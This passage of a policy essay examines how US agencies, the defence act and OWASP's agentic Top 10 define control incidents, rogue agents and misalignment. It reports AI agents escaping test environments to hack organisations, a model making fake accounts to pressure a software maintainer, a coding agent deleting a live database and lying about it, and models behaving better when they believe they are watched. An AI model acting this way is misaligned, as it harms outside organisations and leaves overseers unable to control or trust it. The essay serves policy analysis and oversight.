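A control incident requires actions, so a model that behaves well only while people watch it is outside the definition until it acts. If researchers found written reasoning in which such a model plans to act differently when unwatched, they could try to report this as a near-miss, since it carries a foreseeable risk. But the agencies describe near-misses as revealing gaps in controls, and here the fault is in the model.

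Monitoring practices help less here than in the other cases, because this model gives monitors nothing to report. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, Verma (2026) argues that laboratories moved quickly to lock agents down after the summer's escapes, but their ability to detect loss of control did not keep pace.

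In August, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute replayed the scenario and published the results in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement might be real, or it might come partly from models behaving better when they think they are being tested. A count of control incidents would not distinguish between these explanations.

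### The definition in the NSA's words

Four days after the guidance came out, the NSA (2026) described control incidents differently in a press release, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". This description drops the rule about attackers, so a hijacked agent would qualify, because its owner never intended it to send the statements anywhere. It also adds a requirement of real-world impact, which would exclude an escape that stayed inside the laboratory. The NSA's three examples are unsanctioned network activity, data exfiltration and system compromise, which all concern computers, though the agencies had deliberately included payments and machinery.

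| Case | NIST, NSA and CISA definition | NSA press release | Older cybersecurity definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacked by a planted instruction | No, though steps the agent adds by itself could count | Yes | Yes |
| Agent that deletes backups to save money | Probably, as a breach of implicit policy | Yes | Arguable, because the agent had permission |
| Agent that leaves its test environment to find answers | Yes | Only if there are real-world impacts | Yes, if it breaks a security policy or enters another system without authority |
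| Model that behaves well only while watched | Not until it acts | Not until it acts | Not until it acts |

The press release does not override the guidance, but busy people may read only the press release. The trade press simplified the definition further. The headline of Townsend (2026), *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, suggests malicious agents, although the definition also covers agents that make mistakes.

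### The summer's escapes as a cause

Official guidance seldom includes an explanation of its origins, and the footnotes to this definition cite only US law and NIST's incident guide, SP 800-61. At least three explanations for the text are plausible, and they have different implications for how alignment researchers should spend their time.

The most obvious explanation is the events of the summer. Johnson reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. Johnson links to coverage of an OpenAI agent's breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and to a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes.

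The timing and scope of the guidance suggest that these events prompted it. It was published ten weeks after Meta's breach was in the news on 8 August. CAISI's January request had concerned agents wherever people used them, but the October practices focus on training and evaluation, where the events happened. The agencies would probably not have narrowed the subject in this way without the summer's escapes. They also recommend the technical controls and outside monitoring that security experts had said the companies' test environments lacked.

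The incidents could also explain the rule about attackers, because the agents had broken into computer systems without an attacker telling them to. They do not so easily explain why the agencies extended the definition to payments and physical machinery. The summer's most publicised cases were computer break-ins, which already fitted the older definition reasonably well. The fake accounts in the British test are the closest match to the wider definition, since the agencies' examples include unauthorised interactions with outsiders.

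### The March comments as a cause

The best evidence that the comments produced the text is that the two match in substance. The October footnote quotes the legal definition that Anthropic had criticised in March and adds a new category that does not depend on the three security properties. Borrowed wording, a citation, or a proposal that officials could not have found elsewhere would be stronger evidence.

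Companies seem to have made the request for a better incident definition, since the Technology Policy Institute review attributed it to Anthropic and Microsoft. Mallah and Apollo Research had other priorities, and none of their distinctive terms appears in the October definitions. If a comment influenced the text, it probably came from a company that sells agents, though Anthropic also employs many alignment researchers.

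Officials could have come across the same complaint elsewhere. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, writes in its framework for AI incidents that guides such as SP 800-61 do not adequately address "uncontrollable abnormal behavior". Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, points to an AI incident response framework that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published in autumn 2025, before the US consultation opened. The agencies also built their practices on existing NIST frameworks, as most commenters had asked, but NIST would very likely have done this without being asked.

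On 28 September, 18 days before the guidance, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out the company's early guidelines, including a section on investigating "misalignment incidents". The agencies did not adopt the word "misalignment" either. Their term, "control incident", commits them to less, because it describes a broken limit without implying anything about an agent's aims. They may have chosen it for that reason, or they may already have settled the draft by late September.

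### Staff who already held the concern

The third explanation is that the drafters already had the idea, in which case earlier documents from the same agencies should contain it. The evidence for this is better than for the first two. The October definition is close to the part of CAISI's January scheme of risks that doesn't involve attackers, which covers "uncompromised models". CAISI published that scheme before it received any of the March comments and months before the summer escapes.

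The other two agencies, the NSA and CISA, had also written about agents, publishing advice on adopting agentic AI in May 2026 with the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from Britain, Canada and New Zealand. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, the advice covers five types of risk and lists "behavior risks" separately from privilege and design risks. The label alone does not show whether the agencies had misaligned aims in mind, but they were at least treating an agent's conduct as a distinct problem.

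NIST had also held its workshop on AI incidents before the summer, and in its November bulletin about the workshop it says the work was prompted by a federal directive, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The bulletin describes new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents as an area for future work, and the October guidance is such a resource. Some document about AI incidents was therefore likely even without the escapes, though it might have come later and been more general.

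The idea of an incident without an attacker was not new either. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, sorts AI incidents into intentional ones, such as backdoors, and unintentional ones, such as unauthorised decisions and user error. Its slides, which NIST hosts on its website, draw on a 2021 white paper.

The word "control" may come from the older phrase "loss of control". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, defined loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". Both definitions refer to human oversight, but the October definition requires no consequences and does not mention catastrophe.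 The words they share are too common to show that the October definition drew on the earlier one.

The January scheme treated uncompromised models only as a threat to the three security properties, but the October footnote extends beyond those properties. Either someone changed their mind or different people wrote the two texts. This extension is the part of the definition that the comments most plausibly influenced, because neither the January notice nor most of the summer's break-ins would have required it.

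Most plausibly, staff already had the basic distinction, the summer's escapes gave the agencies a reason to publish quickly and a setting to write about, and the companies' comments may have helped to widen the definition. The agencies would probably have published something similar without the March comments, but NIST might still have been working towards an update of SP 800-61 if the escapes hadn't happened. Drafts and internal emails, some of which a Freedom of Information Act request might produce, could overturn this account. On present evidence, though, the document is a better argument for having informed people inside the agencies before a crisis than for filing comments. It is also some evidence for an alternative to the standards strategy, documenting what agents actually do, because visible incidents seem to have moved officials faster than the consultation did.

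### Criticisms of the guidance

Johnson calls the guidance the federal government's most detailed on securing test environments and notes that it is voluntary. Notifying the government is voluntary too, so a laboratory embarrassed by an escape can keep quiet unless some other rule requires disclosure. The agencies recommend verifying containment before an agent resumes, but they do not require it. OpenAI had gone further in September, writing that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues (reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successes).

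The guidance may not stay voluntary for everyone. The NSA strongly encourages all organisations that use SI to adopt it, and calls it particularly important for those who defend national security systems, including military suppliers. The Defense Department could write the guidance into those suppliers' contracts, as it did with SP 800-171.

People also disagree about who should check the laboratories' work. The agencies recommend partnering with independent external auditors. Johnson reports that critics of Anthropic and OpenAI say the companies already depend too heavily on a few little-known non-profits, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they do not hire established security firms. Security firms know how to investigate a break-in, but they have less experience with a model that may be acting differently because it has noticed it is being tested. Replacing the non-profits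 altogether would therefore lose expertise in this kind of testing.

Another limitation is that the agencies wrote mainly for developers and evaluators, and say only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers. But the definition also covers incidents during ordinary use, so the company that loses its backups could have a control incident without being the main audience for the advice on handling one. It can limit what its agent may access, but it generally cannot inspect the model or change how the developer trained it.

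Victims have the least information to act on. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article in TechRadar, argues that the guidance leaves them dangerously exposed. This is a little harsh, since the agencies do ask organisations to open channels for reports from affected third parties and to coordinate with them. But these measures work only if the developer notices the escape or the victim knows whom to contact. A firm that finds an intruder in its network sees an ordinary break-in, and its logs may contain nothing that links the intruder to a laboratory's test. If hundreds of escapes did go unnoticed over the summer, many of the affected firms have probably blamed a human hacker or noticed nothing.

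## The case for standards: lasting text and wide adoption

By early December 2026 the guidance on control incidents was seven weeks old, and nobody had to follow it. People who favour the standards strategy care less about its first weeks than about what tends to happen to security documents over ten or twenty years. Their argument has four premises:

- Security documents outlive changes of government.
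- Organisations whose staff have never read alignment research adopt them.
- Authors can express misalignment in terms that security officials already use.
- Outsiders can influence the text.

The strategy needs all four conditions. Lasting, widely adopted standards won't help if researchers cannot add to them. If the text they add doesn't address misalignment, wide adoption will only spread that omission.

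### What survived the last change of government

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced its year-old rules on how federal agencies use AI. The new rules have a single "high-impact" category in place of "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" systems, but agencies must still test such systems before use and monitor them afterwards. In July the administration used its AI Action Plan to direct NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide from 2023.

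Security documents did better. Biden's order also required NIST to write a guide to developing generative AI models securely, which became Special Publication 800-218A. The guide has outlasted the order, and NIST still lists it as a source for new work on its project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026. When Trump ordered agencies to write "SI" instead of "AI", NIST renamed the project but did not change its earlier publications.

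This suggests that officials leave security text in place while they rewrite text about safety and rights. But there are few cases, and the surviving documents are mostly about attackers, whom every administration opposes. CAISI's January 2026 notice mentions "misaligned objectives" even though the centre had dropped "safety" from its name, but this adds little evidence that text survives a change of government, because CAISI wrote the notice under the new one. NIST had also cut the misalignment passage from its 2024 draft before the election.

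The closest thing to a real test of whether such text lasts comes from the Defense Department, which adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, during Trump's first term. Under one of them, governability, people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, whatever the cause. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which checks federal agencies' work for Congress, covers the later history. The department reaffirmed the principles under Biden in 2021 and built a programme called Responsible AI around them. In December 2025 Congress told the department to assess its AI models for compliance with them. The principle has therefore lasted through three administrations.

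The programme's meaning was less stable. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued a strategy under which Responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The phrase had stood for making AI safe and trustworthy, and it now also covers removing limits that developers had set.

### The 2026 defence act

Text that Congress enacts can be harder to remove than text an agency issues, because repealing a statute takes another statute. The National Defense Authorization Act is one of the few bills that Congress passes every year, so people try to add many provisions to it. Six days before the fiscal 2026 version became law on 18 December 2025, Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) identified seven sections as promising for AI security. One of them, section 224, allows but does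 not require the Defense Department to set up research institutes. The other six assign tasks to officials, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) and the enacted text show.

| Section | What Congress required | Nearest thing to misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI | None: the listed threats are attacks and leaks |
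| 1513 | A security framework for AI that reaches contractors through procurement rules | Insider threats, but from staff |
| 1533 | A team to write a standard method for assessing AI models | Testing, and compliance with the ethical principles |
| 1535 | A steering committee on AI more advanced than any that exists | People's ability to override AI |
| 6601 | NSA guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states | None |
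| 6603 | Standards for testing AI in intelligence agencies | "Safety" and "trustworthiness", among nine qualities to test |

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, uses the word "alignment" once, where Congress asks whether the department's policies match industry frameworks. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), also in AGORA, does cover insider threats, but lists them under risks "posed to and by the workforce". Mallah argued to NIST that an AI agent can be an insider, but a lawyer reading this text would probably take the insider to be a person. Congress also told the secretary to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

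Section 1535 comes much closer. It puts concern about loss of control into law, though without using that phrase. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), Congress asks some of the department's most senior officials for a policy on systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They must also assess "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence" and propose safeguards that keep people making decisions "to the extent practical".

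There is little public record of what officials have done with these sections. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the steering committee existed, three months after the deadline for creating it. The department does not have to announce the committee, so it may well have met. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and required only one meeting a quarter, which could mean three or four meetings before its report is due on 31 January 2027. In March Senator Jim Banks, in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), pressed Hegseth on the committee's importance for competition with China, which is also part of its remit. If senators' questions focus on China, the committee's members have little reason to spend their few meetings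 on human override. The unclassified part of the report must be public, so outsiders will soon be able to check what the committee has done.

The assessments under section 1533 are further off. The team has until June 2027 to write its method and until January 2028 to apply it to major systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that "major" excludes systems that have fewer than 500 users a year or are still in research or testing. The summer's escapes all happened in testing, so section 1533 would not have covered them.

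Congress also set the assessment team to end in 2030. The steering committee, the provision most closely related to loss of control, ends on 31 December 2027, more than a year before the next president takes office. A proposed amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would instead make preparing for artificial general intelligence a standing duty of the department's chief AI officer.

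### A word in a document and people at work

Keeping misalignment on the agenda can mean that a word stays in a document or that officials keep working on the problem. Advocates often treat these as the same, but the Pentagon's Responsible AI programme is a good example of how much they can differ.

Its 2022 plan assigned 64 lines of effort to offices across the department. The plan stayed in force throughout 2025, but the council that coordinated the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, officials told the GAO. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit, adds that officials blamed other priorities and that four parts of the department had meanwhile run into problems the council could have helped with. In August 2025 the department moved its chief AI officer down a level, to report to an under secretary instead of the deputy secretary. By February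 2026 the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). None of these changes required removing anything from the plan.

The word "alignment" can even stay in a document because officials have decided against alignment work. Basumallik and colleagues quote a line from Hegseth's January strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A count of official documents that mention alignment would include this strategy.

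Work on misalignment can also continue without the word "misalignment". The agencies that issued the October guidance never used it, yet they told laboratories to prepare for agents that nobody had hijacked. In September 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10 per cent or more. Nearly half of the respondents had served in the Defense Department. A survey like this may attract people who are already worried, but it suggests that some officials don't need a standard to learn about the problem and may instead need a job that lets them work on it.

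Written requirements can help auditors catch lapses. The GAO was able to measure the lapse in the Responsible AI programme because the department had written down who should do what, and because a Senate report had asked for a review. The department then accepted both of the GAO's recommendations, to settle the council's roles and meeting schedule and to deal with the staffing problem. An auditor could do much less with the January notice, which gave misaligned objectives as an example and assigned nobody a task. Any such passage is also one of many, since the GAO had counted 94 government-wide AI requirements by July 2025.

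Giving an office a basis in law may do more to keep a subject on the agenda than putting a word into law. Congress did this for the NSA's AI Security Center in the defence act for fiscal 2025, as Lawfare, a legal analysis site, notes. The centre survived the change of government, and NIST, NSA and CISA listed it under its new name, the Super Intelligence Security Center, as an author of the October guidance. This is only one office, and it might have survived without the statute, but its staff were in place when the summer's escapes made the subject urgent.

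### How SP 800-53 reaches suppliers

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is the best evidence that the text of security standards spreads widely. It catalogues roughly a thousand safeguards, called controls, ranging from least privilege to fire protection. Federal agencies have had to select controls from it since 2006, including for systems that contractors run on their behalf. Cloud companies encounter the catalogue through FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use. Companies that only hold sensitive government information encounter a shorter version, SP 800-171, which NIST derived from the catalogue. An IT manager at a small supplier may therefore apply a control without having heard of SP 800-53 or the arguments behind it.

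Congress has started the same process for AI security. Section 1513 tells the Defense Department to draw on NIST's 800 series as far as feasible, and to bind companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. The process is slow. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *CMMC for AI?* that Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract requirements. The department's certification scheme for ordinary cybersecurity began with the defence act for fiscal 2020 and reached new contracts in November 2025, almost six years later. At that pace, section 1513 would reach contracts towards the end of 2031.

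NIST's documents also spread where no contract requires them. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, told financial clients that NIST's frameworks often influence procurement and what supervisors expect, although they are not binding. For that reason, it advised the clients to comment early on agent security.

Figures on adoption are harder to find than examples. The most quoted is an estimate by the research firm Gartner that 30 per cent of US organisations used NIST's Cybersecurity Framework in 2015, with a forecast of half by 2020. In 2020 the GAO found that most of the nine agencies overseeing critical infrastructure, such as energy and water, could not determine who had adopted the framework and were not collecting evidence that it had improved security across their sectors. Defence contractors have also used SP 800-171 inconsistently. These documents do reach a great many organisations,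 but it is much less certain that they change how those organisations behave.

### The unfinished overlays for agents

If misalignment is to travel by this route, the obvious vehicle is a set of overlays that NIST is writing for AI. An overlay is a selection from SP 800-53 with the controls adapted to a particular technology. NIST proposed five use cases in August 2025: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. (The prefix SI in the catalogue already stands for "System and Information Integrity", so the renamed project will produce SI controls for SI.)

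Progress has been slow here too. In its early answers to questions about the project, NIST said it hoped to issue a first draft in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, and that organisations would not have to use the overlays. In January 2026 NIST (2026) published an outline of the predictive AI overlay and moved the first full drafts to April to June 2026. The project page still listed no full draft in late October. The volume on agents is the last of five, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 "pending available resources".

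Neither the project page nor the outline's account of the method mentions misalignment. This may change, since the outline deals with predicting machine breakdowns and screening job applicants, where misalignment hardly arises. The method is a bigger obstacle, because NIST's staff start from the agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. They match each attack to controls in SP 800-53, then adapt the controls to the use case. An agent that deletes the backups to save money has not been attacked, so the taxonomy has no entry for them to start from. They also aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability "of information and users", which keeps the boundary that the October guidance had crossed.

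Several controls in the outline, including least privilege, process isolation and fail-safe procedures, would restrain a misaligned agent anyway. But they would do little to keep misalignment on government agendas, and the same is true of the similar measures that commenters proposed in March.

### The password rules

A standard's long life and wide adoption are only good if its text is right. Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, wrote what may be the agency's best-known bad advice in an appendix to its 2004 Special Publication 800-63. The appendix encouraged people to use passwords that mix capitals, numbers and symbols, and to change them regularly. Burr told the Wall Street Journal in 2017 that he had wanted data on real passwords but found very little, and had relied on a paper from the 1980s.

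Organisations worldwide turned the advice into rules. People complied by putting a capital at the start and "1!" at the end, then raising the number at each change. In 2010 Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter, of the University of North Carolina, tested the effect on more than 7,700 old university accounts. Starting from an earlier password, they could guess a later one within five attempts for 17 per cent of the accounts. With a stolen password file, they could crack 41 per cent within seconds.

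NIST reversed the advice in June 2017, 13 years after publishing it and seven years after that study. Burr said he regretted much of what he had done. Even so, Microsoft kept password expiry in its recommended Windows settings until 2019, and the payment-card industry's 2022 security standard still listed a change every 90 days as one way to comply where a password was the only protection. In 2025 NIST went from advising against both rules to forbidding them for services that follow its guidelines.

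This success is awkward for supporters of the strategy. It is unusually clear evidence that a paragraph from NIST can change what ordinary people do at work, and the text stayed in use long after NIST had given up on it. But the text was wrong, because its author had to write it before anyone had good measurements.

Measurement of misalignment is probably at a similar stage. A standard written now might tell auditors to read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. That is reasonable advice today, but Hayum and colleagues warned that training can teach models to hide their intentions, and later models may not reason in readable language at all. Auditors could still be doing this check ten years after it had stopped giving them any useful information.

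NIST's partial remedy is to publish dated editions, as it does with its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Each new edition lets authors correct mistakes, but it also lets an official leave out a paragraph they dislike. Researchers cannot have text that is both easy to correct and hard to remove, so it matters which passages go where. Test methods belong in a document that NIST revises often. The distinction between a model that someone has attacked and one that misbehaves by itself is unlikely to go out of date, so it could go into a statute or a definition.

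### Misalignment in the Pentagon's own terms

The October definition shows that officials don't need to mention aims to write about agents nobody has attacked. A year earlier, Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) had taken a different approach, describing misalignment in terms of two of the department's existing principles. A model is reliable if it dependably does what its developers or users intend and avoids what they do not want. It is governable if they can control it and, if necessary, disengage it. A scheming model meets neither principle, so an official who accepts them already has a reason to test for scheming.

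Reliability fits misalignment better than the three security properties do because its definition includes the word "intended", so a model can count as unreliable even if nothing leaks or breaks. Reliability also covers ordinary error, but Apollo Research narrowed it by listing eight behaviours to test for, including disabling oversight, copying what the model believes are its own weights, underperforming on purpose, and lying about what it has done.

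The proposal then follows the department's normal way of buying equipment. Testers would look for the eight behaviours in controlled conditions, then in realistic ones, starting where little could go wrong. Before testing, officials would write down the failure rate they would accept, and afterwards they would compare the results with it. Apollo Research conceded that a test that finds no scheming does not prove its absence. It therefore paired these tests with control evaluations, which check whether the surrounding safeguards would contain the model if it were misaligned.

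Two months later, in its reading of the defence act, Apollo Research linked sections 1512 and 1513 to misalignment more weakly. It argued that outsiders or disloyal insiders could induce misalignment by poisoning a model's training data or deliberately designing the model badly. That fits the sections well, because data poisoning is on Congress's list. But an official can deal fully with a poisoned model without accepting that a model nobody has tampered with might also be misaligned. Apollo's link to section 1533 is more useful, because that section requires officials to choose what to test, and scheming tests could go straight into the assessment method due in June 2027.

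### Who got their words in

The consultation of early 2026 gave only weak evidence that comments change official text. The defence act seems to offer stronger evidence that outsiders can influence the text. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, says it advocated directly for section 1513, helped section 1533 survive the negotiations between the House and the Senate, and helped shape both chambers' versions of section 1535.

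Advocacy groups have a reason to overstate their influence to donors, and lobbying for a section is not the same as writing it. Still, the three claims differ in strength, which makes them more believable than a general boast, and the final section 1535 does draw on bills from both chambers. Apollo Research claimed less, writing that section 1533 closely reflected a priority of the administration's AI Action Plan and one of Apollo's own. Even if Americans for Responsible Innovation is right on every point, it exerted its influence through members of Congress and their staff. Also, sections 1533 and 1535 deal with assessment and planning for advanced AI, while the two sections that deal most directly with security, 1512 and 1513, leave misalignment out.

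Comments to the agencies might still make a difference. Congress told the Defense Department to consult industry and academia on the section 1513 framework. NIST runs a discussion channel for the overlays that anyone can ask to join. On 9 November NIST (2026) released the draft of its next attack taxonomy, which now has a separate index of attacks on agents, and it will take comments until 18 December. If NIST keeps to its method, the overlay for agents will start from that index or its successor. In about a day, an alignment researcher could write a comment asking for an entry on agents that misbehave without an attacker. NIST could reasonably refuse, because the document is a taxonomy of attacks.

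## Dilution: how the meaning of misalignment changes in security documents

If NIST rejected such a comment because its taxonomy covers only attacks, alignment researchers would know they had lost. The loss would be harder to notice if the editors accepted the word "misaligned" and reviewers and vendors then rephrased the sentences around it. After a few rounds of edits, an engineer could follow the document exactly without considering agents that nobody has attacked.

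### A definition and a test

Dilution is a change in a document's wording or scope that lets an organisation comply without addressing the original concern, in this case misalignment.

If deleting the word "misaligned" from a security document would not change the actions it recommends or, less often, requires, the word has no practical effect. Suppose a company's rules tell staff to guard against "compromised or misaligned agents" by restricting their permissions and logging what they do. Without "or misaligned", staff would still do both. Now suppose the rules also tell staff to check, before letting an agent make payments, whether it keeps to its spending limit when it has no reason to think anyone is watching. Few people would run that check to catch a hijacked agent, so without the concern about misalignment it would probably be dropped.

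The test needs some care when a document uses other words for misalignment, often with good reason. Security officers already know what an insider threat is, and describing misalignment in their terms is honest if the document still asks for the same action. Mallah's "synthetic insider threat" came with a request to watch agents for long periods in realistic conditions. NIST, NSA and CISA did not use the word "misalignment" in October, but if they deleted the part about actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed, laboratories would lose their guidance on reporting a payment that an agent made unprompted. The October definition is broader than misalignment, which does no harm as long as it still covers misaligned agents and requires someone to act on them. CAISI's January notice does worse on the test, since deleting "misaligned objectives" would leave all 24 questions unchanged.

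The test shows only whether the concern affects what people do. A document can pass it by requiring a useless check, or fail it even though its measures would restrain a misaligned agent quite well.

### OWASP's entry on rogue agents

OWASP's lists are a good place to try the test because people in the field rely on them. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that commenters cited them to NIST in March, along with MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. Most of the items in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, concern attackers who plant instructions, steal credentials or poison an agent's memory. If misalignment belongs anywhere on that list, it belongs in the last item, ASI10, "Rogue Agents".

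Three of the project's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, announced the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. They wrote that some agents had begun to show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", and gave the "Replit meltdown" as their example. The formal definition is narrower. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose host, Chris Hughes, sat on OWASP's review board, quotes it as "Malicious or compromised AI agents that deviate from their intended function".

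The Replit case doesn't fit that definition. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) records that in July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a change freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide talk hosted by NIST, adds that the agent had invented a maintenance task for itself and that, in the words of Replit's chief executive, it "hid it and lied about it". Nobody had compromised the agent, and "malicious" seems too strong. Inventing the task looks like ordinary error. The concealment is closer to misalignment, though a model can also produce a false report by mistake.

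The rest of the entry is closer to the announcement than to the definition. Two vendors have summarised it in some detail. Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a training lesson, explains that the entry covers what happens once an agent has started to drift, whatever the cause. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* lists scheming among the common patterns, along with reward hacking, where an agent games the measure it is supposed to improve. In one of its scenarios, an agent deletes the production backups because this is the most effective way to cut costs. All of these can happen without an attacker.

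An earlier OWASP document may explain the mismatch. In February 2025 the same project published a longer list of threats to agents, which it updated that December as OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025). *Agent Security*, a newsletter review of the longer list, gives misaligned and deceptive behaviours as threat 7 and rogue agents as threat 13, and explains the latter as "compromised agent operations". So "rogue" seems to have meant "compromised" at first, and misalignment had its own entry. No item in the Top 10 has misalignment in its title, and much of the subject now falls under an item with the name, and roughly the definition, of the old entry on rogue agents.

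Vendors can defend either wording as faithful, since "compromised" follows the definition and "misaligned" follows the announcement, the examples and the older list. Sotiropoulos, who chaired the Top 10, used both in one talk. The slides' summary card, marked as a release candidate, begins "Compromised or malicious agents", while the slide explaining ASI10 describes an agent becoming "misaligned or compromised".

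### What the vendors kept

Most of the vendors who restated the list kept misalignment in some form. The clearest exception is Auth0, which sells login and identity software. Its *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026) describes rogue agents as "compromised agents" and assumes a malicious source at the start. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* reprints OWASP's summary card in a diagram, but its page on ASI10 also allows for agents "misaligned through cumulative errors". Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* begins with agents "drifting or being compromised", but mentions only "compromised agents" when it describes the product that detects them.

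Smaller firms often used plainer language. Indusface describes ASI10 as misalignment that develops "without any attacker involvement", Aikido refers to "compromised or misaligned agents", and Straiker's *OWASP Just Released Its First Top 10 for Agentic AI* describes agents that "drift into misaligned behavior" while pursuing their goals. An academic review, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), shortens the item to "rogue agent misalignment".

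| Vendor | Is an agent that nobody attacked included? | Remedies offered for ASI10 |
|---|---|---|
| Auth0 | No | Revoking the agent's credentials |
| Microsoft | In the summary, but not in the product description | Stopping agents from changing their own logic; detecting compromised agents |
| Palo Alto Networks | In the text, but not in the diagram | Watching for unusual behaviour; blocking data theft and contact with attackers' servers; isolation |
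| Aikido | Yes | Governance, sandboxing, behavioural monitoring, kill switches |
| PointGuard AI | Yes | Agent identity, trust scores, signed descriptions of behaviour, kill switches |
| Snyk | Yes in principle, though its example begins with a planted document | Declared limits on the agent's purpose; audits of its output; isolation; monitoring; quarantine |

The remedies do much worse on the test than the descriptions. If Palo Alto Networks deleted its phrase about cumulative errors, its four recommendations would not change. One of them, blocking contact with command-and-control servers, makes sense only against an attacker, because intruders use these servers to direct the systems they have hijacked. If Aikido deleted "or misaligned", a customer would still buy the same sandbox and kill switch.

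The same holds for most of OWASP's advice on ASI10, which Resilient Cyber sums up as governance and logging, isolation, monitoring, and quick containment. The closest to an exception is Sotiropoulos's slides, which recommend regular red teaming for "rogue agent behaviour" as well as for injection attacks. If "rogue" means only hijacked, testers will plant instructions and see whether the agent obeys, but if it also means misaligned, they will also have to give the agent a hard task without planting any instructions and see what it does.

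Snyk's lesson fails the test, but its remedies would also work on a misaligned agent. In the lesson, an invented agent called Indexer maintains a company's search index. It reads a planted memo suggesting that rarely opened documents matter less, and begins to rank security advisories so low that nobody finds them, without ever exceeding its permissions. The lesson fails because the memo was planted, so Snyk could delete every reference to unprovoked drift and keep all its remedies. Snyk recommends regularly checking whether important documents can still be found and sampling what the agent has ranked low. These checks would work on a misaligned agent because people can notice that the advisories are missing without knowing why Indexer ranked them low.

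The companies that wrote most freely about misalignment were therefore still selling tools against compromise. The dilution was less in their wording than in the actions they attached to it, so a researcher who searched these documents for "misaligned" would end up too optimistic.

### Who drew up the lists

OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 security researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers. The 11 members of its expert review board came from organisations such as NIST, Microsoft, Cisco, Oracle, Amazon's cloud business and the Alan Turing Institute. None is listed under an alignment organisation such as Apollo Research, METR or Redwood Research. Sotiropoulos's slides list the British cyber security agency, Airbus, JPMorgan and Rentokil among the bodies OWASP consulted. Alignment researchers may well be among the more than 100 contributors, but they evidently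 did not have much say over the definition.

Microsoft's AI Red Team published a taxonomy of agent failure modes in April 2025. Sotiropoulos and colleagues note that it refers to OWASP's earlier list, and two red team members, Pete Bryan and Daniel Jones, also sat on OWASP's review board. The taxonomy divides failures into security and safety, and then into those new with agents and those already found in older AI systems. A safety failure needs no attacker, so misalignment can be classed as one. One entry, which is fairly close to misalignment, covers an agent that puts its assigned objective ahead of its users' safety. But because the headings are separate, a security officer may read only the security half.

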